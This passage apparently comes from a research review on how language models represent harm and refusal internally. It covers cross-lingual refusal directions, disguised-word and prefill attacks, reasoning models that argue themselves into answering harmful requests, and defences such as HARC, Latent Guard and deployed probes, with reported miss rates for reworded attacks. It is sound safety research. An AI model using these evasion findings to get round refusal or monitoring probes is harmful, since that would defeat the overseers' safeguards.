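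The results of these comparisons also depend on which layer is measured. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, which complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. At layer 30, where the English refusal direction was most effective, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily in both languages, and Bashkir's refusal direction was unrelated to the English one. But Bashkir's direction resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's did at layers 20 to 25. Someone who measured only layer 30 could conclude that the signal was missing altogether. Ivanova is less sure of the Bashkir translations than of the others, so some of the differences may come from the prompts.

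Literal translation also leaves out harmful requests phrased in locally specific ways. According to *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the refusal direction is no longer universal for such prompts in four African languages. A model might understand the words in such a request but miss what it implies, which would be a failure of judgement.

### A hidden word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

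Circuit tracing can show more of the path from words to refusal than a single direction can. It builds a graph of the features that contributed to a chosen token of the reply and how they influenced one another. Anthropic researchers applied it to their model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In one case, the model partly complied with a prompt that asked how to make a bomb but hid the word "bomb".

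As Chen and Lindsey (2025) summarise the explanation in *Circuits Updates*, a model that recognises that a request is about a bomb, but not that it is about making one, will comply. It starts to refuse only when it has connected the two. The model can therefore recover the hidden word without recognising that the request is harmful, because it has not yet combined the word with the rest of the request.

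In this preliminary follow-up, Chen and Lindsey traced a prompt that disguised the same word differently. The model assembled the word and refused. The graph showed a different route to refusal, in which features for "bomb" fed directly into features for harmful requests, while the word asking for instructions to make one contributed very little. Chen and Lindsey had expected this prompt to fall somewhere between the plain request and the successful disguise.

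If that was right, changing what the user wanted should hardly matter. Chen and Lindsey tested this by changing the request to one about detecting a bomb. The model still refused and wrongly described the request as one about creating explosives, although it answers the same harmless question when it is worded plainly. When they strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of their original activation. The model's mention of making explosives therefore came largely from the disguised word rather than from the user's request.

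The graph did not show why the model refused, because much of the input to the harmful-request features came from computation that the method doesn't capture. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the disguise resembled attacks the model had learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence of this. If they are right, disguising a word can make a harmless request look harmful to the model, while a different disguise of the same word can keep the model from refusing a harmful request.

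## Does the model recognise harm once it has begun to answer?

In Llama-3.1-8B, reworded requests and requests disguised as code no longer registered as harmful by the end of the prompt. The model then answered them, and an answer often states openly what the request concealed, so the model might recognise the harm only while it is writing.

### Harm and refusal in the first 32 tokens of a reply

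To test this, Chua and colleagues built a second pair of directions, this time from replies. They collected harmless answers to everyday requests, refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers. Safety-trained models rarely give harmful answers to plain requests, so the researchers obtained these by ablating the refusal direction. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of each reply, then over all replies of each kind. If $a$ stands for these averages, the two directions are

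$$\hat{h}_{\text{reply}} = \frac{a_{\text{harmful}} - a_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert a_{\text{harmful}} - a_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad \hat{r}_{\text{reply}} = \frac{a_{\text{refused}} - a_{\text{harmful}}}{\lVert a_{\text{refused}} - a_{\text{harmful}} \rVert}$$

At layer 27 of Llama, replies to persona-framed and reworded requests projected strongly onto both directions and clustered with ordinary harmful replies. Replies to requests disguised as code projected more strongly onto both directions than harmless replies did, but well below the harmful cluster. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same grouping. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it generates it, even when it did not recognise the request as harmful. They also conclude that the refusal signal returns too late to change the answer.

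The return of the refusal signal doesn't show that the model came close to refusing, because a reading above the harmless level may just be typical of harmful text. In Llama, the reply directions for harm and refusal have a cosine of 0.27 at layer 27. If the average harmful and harmless answers are 10 units apart, the harmful ones therefore score 2.7 units higher along the refusal direction, although the model wasn't refusing when it wrote them. In Qwen the cosine is 0.69, so the difference would be 6.9 units.

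The researchers also took each attack's reading at the token where its signal peaked, which favours high values. Their averages across layers show the same pattern for harmfulness, with strong readings for persona framing and rewording in layers 8 to 28 and moderate ones for code. For refusal, however, the averages for code are negative in Llama's late layers and near zero in Qwen's, so the partial return for code is clearer for harmfulness than for refusal. The harmfulness reading for code may also be too low, because the researchers built the direction from ordinary prose and replies to these prompts probably contain code.

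### Recognising the request or the words of the reply

A high harm reading in a reply could mean that the model has belatedly understood the request, or only that the last few words are about something dangerous. It is hard to tell which, because the harmful answers used to build the direction often begin by restating the request in plain words.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the model replies that are already written. They would place the same 32 harmful tokens after a restyled harmful request and after a harmless one, then repeat this with 32 harmless tokens. If $S(q, t)$ is the harmfulness reading for reply text $t$ after request $q$, then

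$$\text{effect of the request} = S(q_{\text{harmful}}, t) - S(q_{\text{harmless}}, t)$$

$$\text{effect of the words} = S(q, t_{\text{harmful}}) - S(q, t_{\text{harmless}})$$

If the harmful text scores 4 and the harmless text 0.5, whichever request comes before them, the reading depends entirely on the words of the reply. If the harmless text scores 2 after the restyled harmful request, the model must be carrying over some information about that request. Chua and colleagues did not run this control.

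An experiment by Kwon shows that the opening words of a reply can strongly affect such a reading. Kwon gave Qwen2.5-1.5B plain harmful requests and measured the projection onto a prompt-based harm direction at the start of the reply. The projection was 2.80 when the model replied freely and refused, but only 0.22 when the reply was given a compliant opening. A harmless opening on an unrelated subject lowered it further, to −0.82. The requests were the same each time, so the openings caused the change. Kwon therefore treats the projection as an illustration, not as a measurement of the decision to refuse.

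Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, provide further evidence that the text of the reply matters. They interrupted harmful and harmless replies at various points, inserted the assistant-start tokens again, and read the activations at those tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the two kinds of conversation overlapped right after the prompt but became easier to separate as the reply grew longer. The request had not changed, so the additional information must have come from the reply or from the model's further processing of it.

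Either kind of recognition could help a monitor stop a harmful answer. But if the model recognises harm only in its own words, it may still have missed the harm in the request, so the missed-harm account could still be correct.

### Why refusal depends on the first few tokens

A model chooses each token on the basis of everything before it, so the probability of a reply $y$ to a request $x$ is a product:

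$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Safety training can make harmful answers rare by changing only the probabilities of the first few tokens. Suppose it lowers the chance of a compliant opening from 90% to 1%. The model will then almost always refuse, even if it has learned nothing about what to do after a compliant opening. If a restyled request does produce such an opening, the model will probably continue with the answer.

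Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that existing safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on additional examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Afterwards, its predictions differed from the base model's further into harmful replies than before, which suggests that training can extend refusal beyond the opening.

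Zhang and colleagues measured how often models still refuse after being given the start of a harmful answer. In several models, supplying 25 tokens lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%. With 500 tokens supplied, Gemma-2 9B refused 0.4% of the requests, while a version trained to return to refusing partway through a reply refused 58%.

Inserting the assistant-start tokens again was more effective. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of the requests after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but with the extra start tokens it refused over 95%, even after 500 tokens. The request and the harmful text were still in the context, so the model had enough information to refuse. It seems to use that information much more readily at the point where replies normally begin. But the extra tokens may prompt it to make a new judgement, so the experiment doesn't show that it had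 already made one while writing.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. The probes were over 99.5% accurate at the reinserted tokens and consistently less accurate at the last token of the reply. This may be compatible with the strong signal that Chua and colleagues found in ordinary reply tokens, because an average over 32 tokens can reveal a signal that is faint in any one of them, and activations at a single token may mostly relate to the next word.

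Restricting the form of the reply can also prevent a refusal from starting. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares hazardous questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. In the open-ended form, the probability of a word that begins a refusal rises gradually from about layer 11. When the model must answer with a letter, that probability stays near zero, and the correct letter becomes likely in layers 15 to 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating ten attention heads that promote the answer letters raised the refusal word's probability from under 1% to about 5%. Competition from the letters therefore partly explains why the model doesn't refuse, but even after the ablation it was still far more likely to answer than to refuse.

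### Restoring the harm signal early in a reply

Kwon tested whether a stronger harm signal could restore refusal after a compliant opening. The opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 100% to 3%. When Kwon added the harm direction to the reply's activations at layer 12, the model refused 48% of these requests. Random directions of the same size gave an average refusal rate of 14%, although the best of the 24 reached 60%. The harm direction also made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the random directions. On prompts Kwon had not used to compute the direction, refusal rose to 42%, compared with 13% for the random control.

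Kwon also varied where in the reply the direction was added:

| Part of the reply | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Start only | 9% |

The window covers only the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens, so "late" here means from about the eighth token onwards. Chua and colleagues averaged over 32 tokens, so much of the harm signal they measured could come from a part of the reply where adding such a signal would no longer help. Kwon also had to add the direction to the supplied opening. When Kwon added it only to the tokens that the model had written itself, the model refused at most 3% of the requests.

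A stronger intervention used the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied. Adding this difference to the first half of the window restored refusal in 74% of cases, while adding a random vector restored it in none. However, the difference includes whatever accompanies writing a refusal, so the result shows that early activations control the response but doesn't show that the model's recognition of harm controls it.

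The model's tendency to continue what it has started doesn't seem to come from safety training. Kwon blocked the early reply tokens from attending to the supplied opening, which raised the safety-trained model's refusal rate from 3% to 24%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens had no such effect. In the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, the same block cut the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Both versions therefore rely on the opening to continue the harmful answer.

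None of these experiments changed the request or the model's activations at the request tokens. They show how a model can register harm and fail to refuse, but not whether a poem or a story weakens the harm signal. The strength of that signal mattered somewhat even with plain requests. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests, and the harm probe predicted which ones with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72.

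Other evidence suggests that the harm signal has to last for more than one token. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes adding a harm direction at layer 10 of Sarvam-30B, a multilingual reasoning model. In a single pass through the network, the addition made a refusal word more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared before the output. Adding the direction at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction. It also made the model refuse 4% of harmless requests. These additions included the earliest tokens, so the result is compatible with Kwon's finding that late additions barely help.

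### Refusal signals in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they reply, so they have more time to recognise harm and act on it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) examined why some still give harmful answers. They trained a probe on final-token activations from 256 examples of refusals on AdvBench and ordinary replies from a general chat dataset, then applied it to every token of the model's thinking.

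In several poorly protected models, including versions of Llama and Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe's refusal score rose during the thinking and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end the thinking, just before the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which gave fewer harmful answers, showed little or no drop. The drop didn't occur with harmless requests, so the template tokens alone can't explain it.

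The high score during the thinking is harder to interpret because the refusals and ordinary replies used to train the probe also differed in harm and subject matter, so the probe may partly detect that the model is thinking about something harmful. That would still be evidence that the model recognises harm, but not that it intended to refuse and later abandoned that intention.

Yin and colleagues then looked for attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the end of the thinking. Ablating 3% of the heads reduced compliance with harmful requests to below 10%. Cutting the thinking short made the drop in the score smaller and refusals more frequent. Both results suggest that something in the thinking weakens refusal just before the answer, although ablating heads can affect other abilities too.

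In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) place the loss much earlier, at the first token of the thinking. They compared three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal directions taken from the chat models. The two kinds of model had fairly similar refusal projections while reading harmful prompts, but the gap widened at the first generated token. Relative to the average size of the projections, it widened by 189% in the Llama pair, 20% in the smaller Qwen pair and 100% in the larger one.

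At that token, however, the chat model is usually starting a refusal while the reasoning model is starting its reasoning, so some of the gap may reflect the different words. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning models usually began with an agreeable word even when they later refused, so a low reading there doesn't mean the model will answer.

Their interventions give better evidence that the start of the thinking matters. Making the first token a safety-related word lowered compliance with a set of plain harmful requests from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based model and from 49% to 20% in the smaller Qwen-based one. Adding the refusal direction at that token lowered the rates to 7% and 15%.

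The two studies can both be right, even though they tested some of the same models. Refusal could weaken at the first token, recover during the thinking and weaken again before the answer. The studies also measured refusal differently, and Yin and colleagues rescaled every reply to the same length, which could make a brief dip at the start hard to see.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) reran models from different points in their thinking, which removed the need for a probe. They gave four models 1,946 prompts, generated five trains of thought for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each train of thought. Answers varied much less between refusal and compliance once the train of thought was fixed, so whether a model would refuse was not already determined before it began to think.

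For prompts where the thinking made the most difference, the researchers then rewound it sentence by sentence. In the Llama-based model, the first sentence often decided the outcome. For one harmful request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was decided more gradually. How early refusal is determined therefore seems to depend on the model's training, and the first few tokens do not always determine it.

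The harm signal itself can also fade during the thinking. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models that became much more compliant after training on mathematics or code. The models sometimes generated reasons to answer a plain harmful request, for example that the user had a legitimate purpose, and then answered it. In more than 85% of these cases, the written thinking also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

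In one 7-billion-parameter model, Yong and Bach measured 102 such cases along a direction for perceived harm. The self-persuading sentences lowered the projection by 2.9 on average, while regenerated sentences without the excuse changed it by only 0.1. Steering the model back towards perceived harm after the excuse made it refuse more often. The regenerated sentences control well for the earlier text, but their wording also differs from that of the excuse. Part of the drop may therefore come from the excuse's innocent wording, just as the wording of a reply can affect its projection.

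When asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe. That test included no harmless requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The models' unprompted acknowledgements of harm in their thinking are better evidence that they recognised it.

Most of these experiments used plain requests, but Yang and colleagues also tested disguised ones. They trained an artificial token to strengthen refusal and inserted it at the start of the model's thinking. In the Llama-based model, the token cut compliance with plain harmful requests from 37% to 2%, but compliance with a collection of disguised ones fell only from 51% to 23%. They suggest that a disguise often changes the model's assessment of harm while it is still reading the prompt.

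## Does tying recognition to refusal make models robust to rewording?

If a model recognises the harm in a restyled request but doesn't refuse, strengthening the link between its harm and refusal signals should help, as should letting a separate detector act on the harm signal. If the model misses the harm, neither remedy should work, because there is no harm signal to link or detect. Defences can therefore be used to test the two accounts, provided they don't also change what the model recognises.

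### How HARC trains a model

Chua and colleagues designed a training method, HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), after finding that attacks can suppress harmfulness and refusal separately. It trains a small set of added weights, about 1% of the size of the model, to make harmful prompts activate both directions. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at an assistant-start token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, training tries to reduce the loss

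$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Each term is a hinge that shrinks as its cosine rises and is zero once the cosine reaches the margin $m = 0.5$. For a harmless prompt, the loss is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises any positive cosine. HARC applies these losses in up to four layers where the two directions are well separated (layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B).

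The training also applies the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using the directions built from replies. Requests disguised as code show little sign of harm in the prompt, so Chua and colleagues wanted another chance to detect them once the model starts answering. However, the harmful training prompts are paired with refusals, so this part of the training seems to use refusals rather than the beginnings of harmful answers.

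Another term trains the model in the ordinary way to write a refusal after a harmful prompt. The last term preserves other behaviour by comparing the trained model's word probabilities with the original model's on harmless replies:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_w p_{\text{original}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{original}}(w)}{p_{\text{trained}}(w)}$$

Suppose the original model begins a harmless reply with a helpful word 90% of the time and a refusing word 10% of the time. If training changes this to 50% each, the term rises from 0 to 0.37. This term has ten times the weight of the others, so training heavily penalizes refusing harmless requests.

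### Results by kind of restyling

GPT-4o graded the replies to 100 requests for each kind of restyling, from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies). Chua and colleagues rescaled the average grade to run from 0 to 1 and called the result an attack success rate. Llama's 0.47 for rewording means an average grade of 2.9, not that 47% of the requests got harmful answers. On average over four kinds of restyling, HARC lowered the score by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data.

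| | Llama, original | Llama, refusal training | Llama, HARC | Qwen, original | Qwen, refusal training | Qwen, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by another model | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| Persuasive rewording | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| Layered fiction | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Disguise as code | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |
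| Average | 0.430 | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.257 | 0.133 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC's scores for single attacks are all multiples of 0.01, while the original models' scores are multiples of 0.0025, as expected for grades averaged over 100 replies. Rounding or a different scoring method could explain the difference.

Ordinary refusal training produced much of the improvement. In Llama it did slightly better than HARC against rewording, but it also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts. Adding the KL term to ordinary training prevented most of these extra refusals but weakened the defence. On the three attacks for which Chua and colleagues tested each part of the method, this combination achieved about 70% of HARC's total reduction in Llama and half of it in Qwen, and the hinge losses produced the rest.

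Training on both the prompt and the reply gave no more protection than training on one of them. Against code, which motivated the reply loss, the full method scored 0.290 in Llama, compared with 0.270 for the prompt loss alone and 0.220 for the reply loss alone. The full method refused the fewest harmless prompts, but in Llama it refused only about one fewer than the prompt loss alone.

Most other defences made the models safer but less useful. RepBend, which pushes a model's activations on harmful requests away from their usual values, reached an average score of 0.078 in Llama and 0.019 in Qwen, but Llama refused 88% of the harmless XSTest prompts and Qwen refused all of them. Preference training, which teaches a model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones, lowered Llama's score to 0.067 but raised its refusals of harmless prompts to 49%. Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the activations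 behind harmful answers, came close to HARC in Llama, with a score of 0.120 and 11% of harmless prompts refused, but did little for Qwen. Chua and colleagues trained these competing versions themselves and found that the published settings for Circuit Breakers did not suit Qwen.

HARC also worked in larger open models, where the average score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen-2.5-72B. But refusals of harmless prompts on another benchmark, CoCoNot, rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in the Llama model and from 2.7% to 14.8% in the Qwen model, so the claim that HARC avoids excessive refusal is weaker at this size.

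None of these benchmarks includes harmless requests rewritten in the styles used for the attacks. A model that had learned to refuse anything in a persuasive or layered-fiction format would score well in the table, and might still answer XSTest's plainly worded questions.

### Did HARC repair the link or change recognition?

The two hinge terms are independent, so the loss doesn't specifically reward a link between recognition and refusal. Made-up cosines for three harmful prompts illustrate what the loss rewards.

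| Prompt | Harmfulness cosine | Refusal cosine | Harmfulness loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reworded | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Disguised as code | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training would repair the link between recognition and refusal for the persona prompt by raising only refusal, but it would raise only the harm signal for the reworded prompt. HARC therefore trains recognition as well as refusal, so its success can't show that models already recognised the harm.

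The measurements after training support the same conclusion. Llama's reworded prompts had lacked only the harm signal, so training could not have helped by restoring a missing refusal signal. After HARC, these prompts had high projections on both directions, as plain harmful prompts do. The improvement against rewording therefore probably involved a change in what the model represents as harmful, or in how it responds to that kind of text.

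Persona-framed prompts moved into the same region but kept their harm signal, so they would be a better test of the link and best fit the recognised-but-not-refused account. But Chua and colleagues tested compliance only on the four kinds of restyling in the results table, which did not include persona framing.

These shifts are also harder to interpret than the ones measured before training, because HARC made the harmfulness and refusal directions much more similar in the layers it trained. A single shift can therefore look like separate increases in harmfulness and refusal.

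Requests disguised as code stayed close to harmless prompts on both directions, and the score against them fell by less than a fifth in both small models. This fits the missed-harm account. Chua and colleagues give a mathematical reason: they argue that the loss can only amplify a signal that is already present, because its gradient grows with the activation's component along each direction. For the cosine in their loss, the opposite is true. The gradient of a cosine $p$ with respect to an activation $x$ has size

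$$\frac{\sqrt{1 - p^2}}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

which is largest when $p$ is zero. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained none of these test prompts, so the loss never acted on them, and what the model learned from other harmful prompts didn't carry over to code. If so, adding disguised requests to the training data might help, as varied grammar did in *Mood Matters*. The large Llama's score against code fell much further, from 0.688 to 0.242. It may have understood the code better, but its projections for these prompts would be needed to tell.

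A cleaner test would train refusal without changing the model's activations at the request tokens. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, use added weights that switch on only after a chosen token. Researchers could train refusal with weights like these that switch on after the request. Any improvement would then have to come from better use of the information already in the request activations, or from new processing at the later tokens. The test would also need harmless requests in the same styles.

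### Reading the harm signal directly

Latent Guard, a detector from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, does not change the model. It classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster, and a system could use it to cut off the reply when it flags a request as harmful. If it correctly flags a harmful request that the model answered, that would suggest that the harm signal was present and refusal failed for another reason.

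Latent Guard was 75% accurate on persuasive rewordings that had got harmful answers from Qwen2. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, was 17.8% accurate on them. Zhao and colleagues say Latent Guard does especially well on persuasive rewordings and on harmless requests that were wrongly refused. Across all the attacks they tested, they describe it only as comparable to or better than Llama Guard.

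The 75% accuracy is evidence that many persuasive rewordings leave a readable harm signal, but a quarter of them were classified as harmless. All the test prompts in this category are harmful, so accuracy is the same as the detection rate, and a detector that flagged every persuasive text would score 100%. How often harmless requests were wrongly refused is a useful check against flagging everything, but those requests are plainly worded, so harmless requests in persuasive language would be a better check.

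The result also differs from the finding in Llama-3.1-8B, where reworded requests projected below the level of harmless ones. Both findings may be right, since the models and rewriting methods differ. Zhao and colleagues report that the harm signal stayed strong for only some attacks, whereas the refusal signal was generally suppressed.

Latent Guard has one clear advantage over HARC, which is that it better withstands further training. Training a model to accept harmful requests left the harm signal that Latent Guard reads largely intact, whereas Chua and colleagues found that someone with access to the weights could undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples.

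More elaborate detectors have higher reported accuracy. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tracks how the harmfulness projection changes from layer to layer, including the layer where it first appears. On adversarial prompts, its detector had an F1 score of 98.4, compared with 96.9 for guard models. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports more than 94% accuracy under attack for a detector tested on seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Both detectors use trained classifiers, which may learn the typical phrasing of a benchmark and fail on new datasets.

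Oldfield and colleagues also provide direct evidence that a monitor can succeed without access to the computation it is meant to monitor. They trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output had changed a model's answer. Some monitors had the activations from the run that produced the answer. Others had only activations from the same model processing an altered transcript, such as one with the same wording but the whole conversation packed into one message. Access to the original run raised the AUC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

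These monitors have trained weights throughout the model and can do much more of their own processing than a simple probe. The study also did not cover harmful requests. The small difference doesn't rule out that the monitors used the model's recognition, because a model that reads the same text twice may recognise the same things both times. But the difference does make a successful monitor weaker evidence about what happened in the original run.

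### Probes in deployed models

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To test the probes on unfamiliar phrasing, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each attack request into a narrative, and used an automated rater to check that the resulting answer was still harmful. They also applied known jailbreaks, such as added suffixes, to the plain requests. None of the probes in the table were trained on either kind of prompt.

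| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Narratives missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Probe found by automated search | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the text | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to classify the text | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

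The selected probe missed five times as many narratives as plain attacks, but it caught known jailbreaks more often than plain attacks. A narrative can replace the words of the request, as indirect wording does, while additions like suffixes leave them in place.

Gemini could recognise the harm in some narratives that the probe missed. When asked to classify the text, Flash missed only 20.7% of the narratives, so at least 21.8% of all the narratives must have been missed by the probe on Flash's activations but caught by Flash itself. Flash may have recognised the harm in these only because it was asked to classify them. The text classifiers also missed more narratives than plain attacks, so the narratives themselves are probably part of the difficulty. Some may express the harmful aim less clearly.

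The miss rate also depends on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on other data and weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. One version of their probes missed 3.9% of the narratives but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The harmless test sets include ordinary traffic and legitimate security questions, but not harmless narratives, so narrative style alone could explain some of the misses.

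Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. They recommend passing cases where the probe's result is uncertain to a language model. Combining the two gave fewer errors overall than using either alone, but they acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

Anthropic's published results look better, though they measure something else. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe monitors both the request and the reply, so it can flag harm that becomes explicit only in the reply. Training averages its scores over 16 tokens, so a single alarming word doesn't trigger it.

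The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by people hired to attack the system, none of whom had contributed training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Using new attackers makes this a fair test of unfamiliar attacks, but they may have used techniques similar to those in the training data, and the figure isn't broken down by style. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate text classifier did, which suggests that it responds partly to subject matter.

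The mistakes of the probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, so combining a probe with a classifier caught more attacks than combining two classifiers. The final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues measured the combined system, so these results don't show how well the harm signal alone survives rewording.

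The results for HARC and Latent Guard come from open models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, though the largest model in HARC's tests had 72 billion. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 are large commercial models, but newer ones have replaced them. Developers still use probes in these newer models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes to detect cyber misuse of Claude, and *Section 3*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes for three categories of cyber activity, from clearly malicious to legitimate but risky. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra pause a reply when their activations suggest that harmful content is coming, and a separate check decides whether it can continue.
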